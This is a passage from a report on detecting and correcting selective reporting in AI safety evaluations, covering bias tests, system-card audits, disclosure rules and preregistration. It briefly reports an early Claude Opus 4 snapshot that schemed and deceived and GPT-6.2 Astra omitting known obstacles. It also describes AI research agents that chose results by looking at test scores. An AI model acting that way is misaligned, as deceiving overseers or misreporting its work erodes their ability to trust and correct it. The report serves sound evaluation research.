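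Faridani's test measures how far the published results lie from the nearest distribution that honest reporting could have produced. It found distortions in all four research designs examined in a set of 19,155 results from economics journals, and rounding could not explain them. Neither this test nor the older ones found any distortions in 17,680 results from 5,310 large medical trials.

### Funnel plots

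A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its precision. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the true value, so the points form a funnel. If small studies with unfavourable results are missing, one side of the funnel has a gap. A common numerical version is to divide each estimate by its standard error and regress the result on the inverse of the standard error. An intercept other than zero suggests bias.

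Funnel plots missed the known selection in the antidepressant trials. Of the 74 trials, 23 had no published results, but *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* reports that funnel plots of the published data looked symmetrical for all 12 drugs. A funnel plot can reveal missing studies only if selection has affected small studies more than large ones.

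Another problem is that a low failure rate has a smaller standard error than a high one, even when the tests are the same size. With 200 requests, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points at a failure rate of 1% and 1.5 points at 5%. Tests that find few failures therefore look more precise. Selection has the opposite effect, because the small, imprecise tests that remain after it tend to have low failure rates. The two effects may partly cancel out.

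### An open release rule produces the same numbers

Even a clear sign of selection among safety results wouldn't show that anyone had hidden anything. Suppose two developers test models that all have a true failure rate of 5%. The first announces that it will release only models that pass, trains a new model whenever one fails, and publishes the full result for the model it releases. The second retests a single model on fresh requests until it passes, then publishes that result as if it were the only one.

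Both developers publish the first count of 6 or fewer, so each possible count has the same probability for both. If thirty developers followed the first rule and thirty followed the second, each group would publish thirty passes. The excess test would find the same excess in both groups, and any other test on the published counts would be equally likely to flag either group. To tell the groups apart, an analyst would need to know what happened before publication.

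A third possibility is that developers fix their models before release and the passes are deserved. SecureBio's second test of GPT-6.2 Astra gave a perfect score because OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour on that test. If companies don't launch models that fail, readers should expect system cards to show an unbroken run of passes. Such a run isn't evidence of misconduct, but it does mean that readers should not treat the results as a random sample of the models tested.

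### Correcting for a known reporting rule

A reader who knows the reporting rule can correct for it without knowing why the developer adopted it. Larry Hedges developed an influential model of this kind in 1992, in which the chance of publication depends on a study's p-value. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, give the general formula. If θ is the true value, *f*(*x* | θ) is the probability of result *x* before selection, and *p*(*x*) is the chance that result *x* gets published, then the probability of *x* among published results is

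*p*(*x*) × *f*(*x* | θ) / E[*p*(*X*) | θ].

The denominator is the overall chance that a study with true value θ gets published.

For a developer that publishes only passes, *p*(*x*) is 1 for counts from 0 to 6 and 0 for higher ones. The Poisson distribution is a good approximation for small counts. If λ is the average number of unsafe answers in 200 requests, the probability of a published count *x* is

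(λˣ / *x*!) / (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁶/6!).

The corrected estimate is λ/200, where λ is the value that makes the observed count most probable. The table compares this estimate with the one for a developer that publishes the lowest of twenty independent counts.

| Published count | Taken at face value | If only passes appear | If it is the lowest of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
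| 4 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 3.0% | No upper limit | 5.7% |

When only passes are published, the correction is small for a comfortable pass and large for a narrow one. A weak chatbot would rarely give as few as three unsafe answers, even in the tests it passed, so correcting a result of three barely changes the estimate. The correction still adds uncertainty, raising the 95% upper limit for the true rate from about 4% to about 6%.

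A published count of 6 unsafe answers sets no upper limit on the failure rate. A chatbot that failed most requests would almost never pass, but if it did, its count would almost certainly be 6, the highest passing count. Among published results, a count of 6 therefore becomes more probable as the assumed failure rate rises. To rule out very high rates, the reader needs other information, such as how many attempts the developer could have made.

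The last two columns show how much misidentifying the rule can change the estimated rate. With three unsafe answers, the estimated rate is 1.6% under one rule and 3.6% under the other, and readers can't tell from a single published count which rule applies.

Knowing how many results are missing also helps. In the original example, the chatbot's three passing configurations gave 4, 5 and 6 unsafe answers, an average of 2.5%. Suppose the developer published only those three counts, and all its configurations had the same true rate. A reader who knew that only passing results were published would estimate that rate at 4.4%, with a standard error of more than 2 percentage points. A reader who also knew that 17 other configurations had failed, but not by how much, would estimate it at 4.8%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

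### Estimating the rule from repeated studies

Outsiders usually don't know the reporting rule, but Andrews and Kasy show how to infer part of it from replications. Suppose researchers repeat every published test with the same method and a new sample of the same size. Without selection, published passes that fail when repeated should be as common as published fails that pass. If 40 published passes turned into fails and only 4 published fails turned into passes, a pass must have been about ten times as likely to be published as a fail.

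Andrews and Kasy applied this method to large replication projects in experimental economics and psychology. They estimated that significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones.

A second method, which needs no replications, compares precise studies with imprecise ones. Without selection, the imprecise results should be a noisier version of the precise ones. In research on the minimum wage, this method suggests that studies finding significant job losses were about three times as likely to be published as studies finding no significant effect. In research on deworming children, it suggests that insignificant results were more likely to be published, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no selection.

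Both methods estimate only the relative chances that different results are published. They can show that passes were ten times as likely to be published as fails, but not whether developers published all their passes or one in a hundred. The replication method also requires that replications be published regardless of their results. The comparison by precision requires that precise and imprecise studies examine similar true effects, which would be doubtful if developers ran longer tests on the models that worried them most.

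### Testing again on fresh prompts

An independent retest doesn't require knowledge of the reporting rule, because the luck in the developer's chosen result doesn't carry over to fresh requests.

Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, turned this idea into a formal check on machine-learning papers. In their model, a reporter tests a new algorithm on many datasets and publishes only the most favorable results. If the reporter can leave out more than half of the available datasets, requiring results on more datasets makes a false claim easier to support, because the random error shrinks while the bias remains.

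They therefore propose an inspector who runs the algorithm on a second, randomly chosen group of datasets. Let m₁ be the average improvement on the reporter's *n*₁ datasets and m₂ the average on the inspector's *n*₂. If the individual results have a standard deviation of 1, the inspector calculates

*z* = (m₁ − m₂) / √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

and reports bias if *z* is too large for chance.

Komiyama and Maehara tried this with two standard prediction methods on 66 real datasets. Gradient-boosted trees did better than logistic regression on average, but a reporter who chose the five best datasets for logistic regression could claim the opposite with a p-value of about 0.003. An inspector who picked five datasets at random detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials. The reporter's selection was as biased as possible, so milder selection would be harder to detect.

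Proving that a developer selected its safety result may take more data than correcting the estimate. Suppose the developer published 4 unsafe answers in 200, and a retest on 200 fresh requests produces 10. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 5% of the time, so the evidence of selection is borderline. If the retest instead used 1,000 fresh requests and produced 50 unsafe answers, that probability would fall only to about 3%, because the developer's original test is still small. But the larger retest would provide a separate estimate of 5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 3.8% to 6.5%. A buyer could then conclude that the chatbot exceeds the 3% limit without deciding whether the developer selected its result.

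A score may be worse on a retest for reasons other than selection. The new requests may be harder, as Recht's team concluded about the new ImageNet photographs, or the developer may have updated the chatbot's safeguards since the first test. Running an unselected configuration on both sets of requests would help separate these explanations, because harder requests should lower its score too.

### Comparison with a complete record

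The most convincing evidence of selective reporting comes from comparing published results with a complete list of the tests. One example is the antidepressant comparison in the first section, which Erick Turner and colleagues published in 2008 using the FDA's files as the list. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* explains that companies had registered these trials with the agency to support approving a drug or changing its label, so the files listed them whether or not anyone later published them. The trials included 12,564 patients.

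According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, the drugs' effect was 32% larger in the published trials than in all the trials submitted to the FDA. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* gives results for individual drugs, and the table shows four of them.

| Drug | Fall in estimated effect when FDA data replace published data |
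|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | 10% |
| Paroxetine CR | 11% |
| Mirtazapine | 39% |
| Nefazodone | 41% |

Fluoxetine and paroxetine CR had no unpublished trials, yet their estimated effects were about a tenth smaller in the FDA's reviews than in journal articles. Some of the articles had reported analyses selectively. Turner's team could detect this because the FDA held the trials' results as well as a list of them. A list alone would have shown only that every trial had been published.

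The complete record can also be used to check the statistical tests. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* used the antidepressant trials as one of its examples because the FDA's data had already shown strong selective reporting there. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) later updated the comparison to include newer drugs.

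Only this kind of comparison can distinguish the two developers who publish the same thirty passes. One developer's records would show thirty released models and a number of rejected ones, and the other's would show repeated tests of the same models.

### Audits of AI research

The closest recent application to AI is *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which audited Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both systems plan experiments, run them and write papers without human help. The audit covered ordinary machine-learning research, not safety reports.

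Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems choose what to report by looking at test scores. Good practice is to choose a method using training and validation data, and to use the test data only once, at the end. They took 20 research projects and picked five candidate results from each, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then made a second version with the test scores reversed and the training and validation scores unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both versions.

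| Candidate chosen, by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems changed their choices, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate about half the time once that candidate had the highest test score. This is direct evidence of selection, because the researchers changed one part of the results and saw the choices change. The method requires access to the system that makes the choice, but no assumption about what an honest distribution looks like.

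The researchers also measured how well a language model could find this flaw in finished work. They gave it 200 projects, half of which had the flaw.

| Material available to the auditor | Correct verdicts | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 53.5% | 32% | 25% |
| Paper, logs and code | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

The auditor did little better than chance when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code doubled the share of flawed projects it caught, but it still wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound ones. If only one project in ten were flawed, about four in five of its warnings would be false alarms, even with the logs and code. The auditor could help people decide which projects to examine, but its verdict alone would be a poor basis for an accusation.

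Other recent work on AI addresses related questions. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, gives rough estimates of how far the scientific literature overstates success and argues that AI systems trained on it could make the distortion worse, but doesn't test any AI company's results for selection. Gringras's specification curves show how much analysts' choices can move a safety result, but not whether a developer took advantage of those choices. Singh and colleagues discovered Meta's private variants on Chatbot Arena by questioning the models, not by analysing published scores.

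No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied any of these detection tests to developers' safety reports. An analyst would need dozens of comparable results with exact counts, and the tests that examine a whole curve have usually needed thousands. Such data would be hard to assemble. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Ulurmak and Kurban also found that organisations use different safety protocols and judges, and allow attackers different numbers of attempts.

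## What developers disclose and the rules proposed for complete reporting

To correct for selection, a reader needs facts that only the developer has, such as how many configurations it tried and how it chose one. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have audited what developers publish about their tests. They worked from public documents, so they could judge how fully a company described a test but could not count the results it left out.

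### Three system cards and one checklist

The most detailed audit uses STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 items cover the threat, scoring, elicitation, results, comparison with human experts and conclusions. It grades how well a company describes a test, not the quality of the test.

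Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. They chose cards that were more detailed than most, so other companies would probably have scored worse. Two researchers graded most of the benchmarks separately, all three settled disagreements together, and the companies could object before the grades became final.

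The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude card met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the Gemini card at most 5 of 19. Developers could easily supply much of the missing material, since 16 of 23 items appeared at least partly in one or more of the cards.

Seven items appeared in none of the cards. No company gave full details of its elicitation, such as the prompts, scaffolds, sampling settings and computing time, so readers can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or from inadequate elicitation. Reed and colleagues think companies may keep these details private because the information could help attackers or have commercial value. No company stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusion, either.

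One of their examples shows how a choice that a developer doesn't discuss can affect a reader's conclusion. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find faults in laboratory procedures, in a form with one right answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder form in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI can't have picked the easier form to avoid this result, because it published the o3 system card before SecureBio made the recommendation. But it did not explain in the card that the easier form might hide a difference.

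Checking a report against STREAM would reveal that omission but not selection among configurations, because a developer could meet every item by describing only the best of twenty runs in full detail.

### Tests with and without safeguards

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, asked the narrower question of whether companies report a model's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards as well as its behaviour with them. The table combines the findings in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* with a shorter account, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025).

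| Developer and models | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Reported for a "low-refusal" version, with no refusal rate | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported, with no refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (chemical and biological risks) | One sentence, which does not identify the version | The same sentence |
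| Alibaba, Qwen 2 and 2.5 | Not reported | Basic tests only |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | Not reported | Not reported |

These models date from 2024 and January 2025, and some companies have changed their practices since then. For example, SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives results with and without the biological filters.

A label such as "without safeguards" may also be inaccurate. Meta said it ran some of its cybersecurity tests "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. A low score in such a test may be partly due to refusals rather than a lack of skill.

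Bowen and colleagues demonstrated on a small scale why readers need both figures. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
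|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

If a company published only the first column, o1 and GPT-4o would look alike, as would o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro if it published only the second. If someone bypassed the refusals, o1 could give them more help.

### Why a result may be missing

The largest audit covers social impact, which overlaps only partly with safety. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model. It graded each report on bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. A topic scored 0 if the developer reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result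 with little detail about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

The developers' reports averaged 0.72, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.62. Selection probably explains part of that gap, because the researchers collected developers' reports whether or not they contained an evaluation but found outside work by searching for evaluations. An outsider who tested nothing therefore could not lower the outside average.

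The comparison over time doesn't have this problem. Meta scored 3 on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, 1 for Llama 3, 0 for Llama 3.2 and 3.3, and 1 for Llama 4. Meta had shown it could report such tests in detail and then largely stopped, though the scores don't show whether it also stopped running them.

A missing result can have several causes, and only one of them is selective reporting.

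| What happened | Selective reporting? | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never ran the test | No | A complete log with no such run |
| It ran the test and withheld the result because of what it showed | Yes | A logged result, and a reason for withholding it that depends on the score |
| It withholds all results of that kind for security or commercial reasons | No | A rule that it adopted before seeing the result |
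| It has not published the result yet | Not if the delay is unrelated to the result | Later publication, and the reason for the delay |

Interviews with developers suggest that the first two causes both occur. One employee of a commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run social impact evaluations only when these help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulators. Another said that companies don't want to look bad on environmental impact, "so they just don't report anything". The second remark is the closest any of these audits comes to evidence of withholding, but it is one anonymous person's view of an industry and doesn't establish that any particular company measured its emissions and hid the figure.

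### Which version a score describes

A developer that tests several snapshots can publish the score of the released one, the highest score or the lowest. Which score makes the model look safest depends on whether the test measures refusals or dangerous capabilities. STREAM has items for the exact model version and for representative statistics such as the mean and maximum, but it does not require a developer to list the versions it tested but did not report.

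Outside testers often receive a version of a model that the public never gets. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had examined an early snapshot and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived at such high rates. Anthropic said it had since reduced a related fault. Apollo's findings did not cover the released model, for which readers had Anthropic's own account.

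That disclosure counts against the idea that system cards contain only passes. So does OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6.2 Astra left out known obstacles more often than its predecessor. SecureBio also published its result from before OpenAI's repair, although reporting only the later score would have been accurate for the updated configuration.

These examples show that the two companies don't publish only good news, but they don't show what share of unfavourable results the companies publish. A company may disclose a bad result because it has fixed the problem, because an outside tester already knows about it, or because it publishes everything. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to compare the card with the company's list of runs.

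### What a complete report contains

To interpret a published pass, a reader needs to know how many configurations the developer tried, what rule it used to choose among them, all the results or at least their distribution, and how the chosen configuration did on a fresh test. The hypothetical chatbot with 4 unsafe answers in 200 illustrates how each of these helps.

With the previous section's corrections, this result suggests a failure rate of 4.4% if it is the lowest of twenty counts from equally safe configurations, but 2.5% if the developer publishes any count that passes. To correct the result, readers therefore need to know how the developer chose what to publish as well as the number of attempts.

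Readers can use the full set of counts to check the assumption behind the correction. The chatbot's counts ran from 4 to 16, about the spread expected from chance alone. If nineteen configurations had given between 14 and 18 unsafe answers and one had given 4, that one would probably have been safer than the others, and 4.4% would be too high.

The fresh test depends least on assumptions. Suppose the developer sends the chosen configuration 1,000 new requests and gets 40 unsafe answers. The estimate is then 4.0%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 5.4%, whatever the developer did earlier. With invented numbers, a complete report could fit into a few sentences:

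*We tested 20 configurations on the same 200 requests and chose the one with the fewest unsafe answers. The counts ranged from 4 to 16, and the full list is in the appendix. We excluded no runs. The chosen configuration, which is the one we released, gave 40 unsafe answers to 1,000 new requests that we had not used before.*

The fresh test can't replace the other three items. It measures the released configuration, while the failed attempts help a reader judge the developer's methods and its next model. The developer must also run only one fresh test or report all of them. Otherwise, it could repeat the test until it got a good result.

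### How the proposed standards compare

STREAM covers part of this list. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead presents software that gathers published results into standard records and shows readers what is missing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a form that researchers would complete before such an experiment.

| Item | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | Vaccaro's form |
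|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations tried | Number of runs, but not of configurations | Left to separate preregistration systems | Number of prompt versions, and models tested in development |
| Selection rule | No item | Left to separate preregistration systems | Exclusions, main outcome and decision rule, all fixed in advance |
| Every result or the distribution | Mean or maximum, uncertainty, and results under other conditions | Published results only, with a warning where they disagree | All analyses that the researcher registered as tests of a hypothesis |
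| Fresh test of the choice | No item | Holdout sets appear in the framework, but the software relies on published material | New data, because registration comes before the main experiment |

Of the three forms, only Vaccaro's directly requires a count of earlier attempts. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before registering one. This is often a legitimate way to develop a test, but readers should know about it because the researcher may have chosen the fifteenth prompt for producing the expected result. The form is for behavioural experiments, so a developer would have to add snapshots and safeguards to it.

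A fourth proposal, *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), combines preregistration and reporting in one protocol for AI evaluations. Two of its ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office. The protocol requires a time-stamped preregistration, according to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. A preregistration can fix the selection rule and the intended number of runs, neither of which STREAM covers. A time stamp alone doesn't show what the developer ran before filing the plan, so the count of earlier attempts has to come from another source.

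Evaluation Cards has the advantage of being in use. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models, mostly from capability benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was missing from 93.9%. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

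Some of these gaps may come from the software rather than the developers. The median benchmark had 3 of its 28 documentation fields filled (10.7%), but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation record to draw on. The field for a preregistration link was empty for all 635, but evaluators may still preregister their studies. Gringras, for example, published a plan for his study of scaffolds.

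Two other findings are harder to attribute to the software. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to compare a score with. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of them.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than these proposals in one respect, because companies that sign it agree to report to a regulator. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* quotes the code's second draft, under which a company would compare a model's risk with and without safeguards.

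The final code, published in July 2025, keeps that comparison. For the most capable models, a company that signs it must send the AI Office a report with all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic (large-scale) risks. The company must describe how it elicited the model's abilities and scored the answers, and how the scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops the company from showing only its best transcripts.

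These duties cover much of the third item on the list, the results themselves. The code doesn't expressly require companies to report how many configurations they tried or what rule they used to choose among them, or to run a fresh test of the one they chose. The word "relevant" also leaves room for judgement, since a company could sincerely regard a discarded snapshot as irrelevant to the model it released. The full report goes to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary with sensitive material removed, so customers could know very little about selection even when the regulator is well informed.

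### Registering a test before the next model exists

Preregistration works in medicine because researchers commit to a plan before they have any data. Language models weaken this safeguard because researchers can quickly try many prompts on an available model and then register the one that worked. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop their method on current models, register it, and run the final analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards.

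They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate the wide availability of chatbots, so the correct share of AI text is assumed to be zero. In the second, a model read what 100 people had eaten on two consecutive days and chose the day on which each person had consumed fewer calories. It should have chosen the second day about half the time. Neither task measures safety, but in both a researcher could get a false finding by choosing certain configurations.

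The researchers used 11 configurations that varied in prompt, sampling settings and number of items per request. They ran these on 14 models before registering their plan on 25 March 2026, then added six models released after that date. They counted a result as false if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Whenever a configuration gave a false result on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model that gave usable answers. The last column below is a separate tally from their published scores.

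| Task | False result again on the next model | False results among all usable combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 6 of 23 (26%) | 23 of 197 (12%) |
| Calories | 12 of 44 (27%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |

The plan would have stopped nearly three quarters of the false findings. On the calorie task, a configuration that had produced a false result on one model was hardly better than a random one at producing a false result on the next. On the peer reviews, such a configuration was still about twice as likely as a random one to mislead.

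The protocol could not remove false results caused by chance rather than selection. With 100 food diaries, a model that guessed at random would score at least 53% about 31% of the time. A stricter threshold or a larger sample would make such results less likely.

The registered part of the experiment was small. Seven configurations had given false results on the last model before registration, and one of them gave a false result again on the first model afterwards, xAI's Grok 4.20. Using the full data, Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who registers the configuration that had given the strongest or most frequent false results in the past. The plan still stopped at least 60% of the false findings. It stopped at least half if the researcher accepted models from only one company, but that figure is based on very few cases.

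Waiting for a new model is not enough to prevent false results unless researchers also commit to a configuration beforehand. Four of the six later models gave a false result under at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who waited and then searched the configurations again would often have found one.

### When the developer controls the next model

The plan works only if the researcher has no access to the next model when registering the test. But a developer testing its own model may have had working snapshots for months before release. It can run its tests on them privately, register the configuration that did best, release the model a week later and present the registered test as a prediction.

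If all twenty of the invented chatbot's configurations have a true failure rate of 5%, at least one will probably pass by luck. Suppose the developer then registers that configuration with the same 200 requests and repeats the test after release. If the sampling settings involve little randomness, the chatbot will give almost the same answers and pass again. The plan's time stamp is accurate, but the second result provides almost no new evidence.

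A developer also decides which snapshot becomes the next model and when it comes out. If the registered test goes badly on one snapshot, the company can release another and call that one the first eligible model. An academic who registers a plan to test the next model from any of four companies controls neither decision. A developer can't avoid the problem by testing another company's model, because its customers want to know about its own.

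The remedy is for the developer to fix one configuration before an outside body draws test requests that the developer has never seen. The chosen configuration in the example would have only a 12% chance of passing a fresh set of 200 requests.

A developer can also cheat by filing several plans and mentioning only the successful one. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, a registration site, flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that OSF, another registration site, requires plans to become public after a waiting period. The Manifund appeal, written by someone seeking money for the idea, proposes a technical layer that would make any later change to a plan detectable. A common method is to publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash almost certainly changes. A developer can use this to prove that it kept to a plan without revealing the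 plan early. But someone still has to count the hashes, because a developer could publish twenty and later reveal the plan behind only one.

### A run log outside the company

A developer could prove how few attempts it made if an outside body logged them and the test couldn't be taken without that body. Suppose an independent body holds the 200 requests and sends them to whatever configuration the developer submits. Every attempt then passes through that body, so its count is complete. Chatbot Arena is already in this position, since every vote on a private variant goes through its website. *The Leaderboard Illusion* proposes that Chatbot Arena forbid companies to withdraw scores.

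Each log entry would record the time, the configuration, the version of the test, the scoring method and the result. The log would also include runs that crashed or that the developer excluded, with the reason. A team might check failed runs for faults but accept passes without checking. An outsider could use the log to see whether the team had applied the same standard to both.

The log doesn't have to prevent private practice. Suppose a developer writes its own 200 requests, tries twenty configurations on them and submits only the best to the outside test. The outside score is still unbiased for that configuration if the developer submits once and the outside requests are new to it. Problems arise if the developer learns the outside test's style well enough to train for it, or submits repeatedly and reads the scores each time. The body running the test would therefore need to replace its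 requests regularly and publish the number of submissions beside each score.

Records inside a company are easier to introduce but weaker as evidence. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for deploying language models in high-stakes work, requires the team to write a card for every iteration, including abandoned ones, with the configuration, its scores and the decision that followed. A company could still lose or rewrite a card. An auditor could reduce that risk by comparing the cards with the company's billing and computing records, which would be harder to alter consistently.

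### Cost, security and changing tests

Developers can fairly object that they work to tight schedules and that forms take time. Reuel and colleagues concede in their description of Evaluation Cards that developers have not widely adopted documentation that people must fill in by hand. But software can record most of a run log automatically, because it already has the settings and scores. In the chatbot example, the original twenty tests used 4,000 requests, so a fresh test with 1,000 more would add 25%. Fresh tests cost much more in studies where volunteers or experts spend days with a model. A developer that can't afford to repeat such a study could still state how many versions it tried and how it chose among them.

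Security is a reason to withhold attack methods and hazardous questions, but usually not to withhold the fact that a company tried 20 configurations and 17 failed, though disclosing this may embarrass the company. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give details that are dangerous to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. Reed and colleagues accepted such a statement in place of the details in the STREAM audit. Readers would need to know what the body checked, because a statement that the elicitation followed good practice doesn't mean that the developer disclosed every run.

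The hardest objection is that good testers change their tests as they learn. A team looking for unknown forms of deception can't list every prompt in advance, and a rigid plan might stop it from following up a suspicious answer. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may reasonably prefer an overall judgement to fixed thresholds. They suggest that a company publish in advance what kind of evidence would raise its estimate of the risk, while remaining free to revise its view later.

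A team can also separate exploration from the final test. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a small study of a system that writes personalised content, treated all cases before its formal test as diagnostic. The researchers fixed the test's data, scoring rules and stopping point in advance, along with the number of changes they could make to the system. They kept every failed attempt. After seeing the formal data, they could not tune a later version on it and present the result as independent confirmation.

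The same approach would suit a search for deception. The team could explore freely for a set number of hours, log what it tried, and then write down the tests it will run on the final snapshot. If those tests revealed a new problem, the team could investigate it, change the model and test again. The system card would then report both rounds of final tests, and the second round would need new test material.
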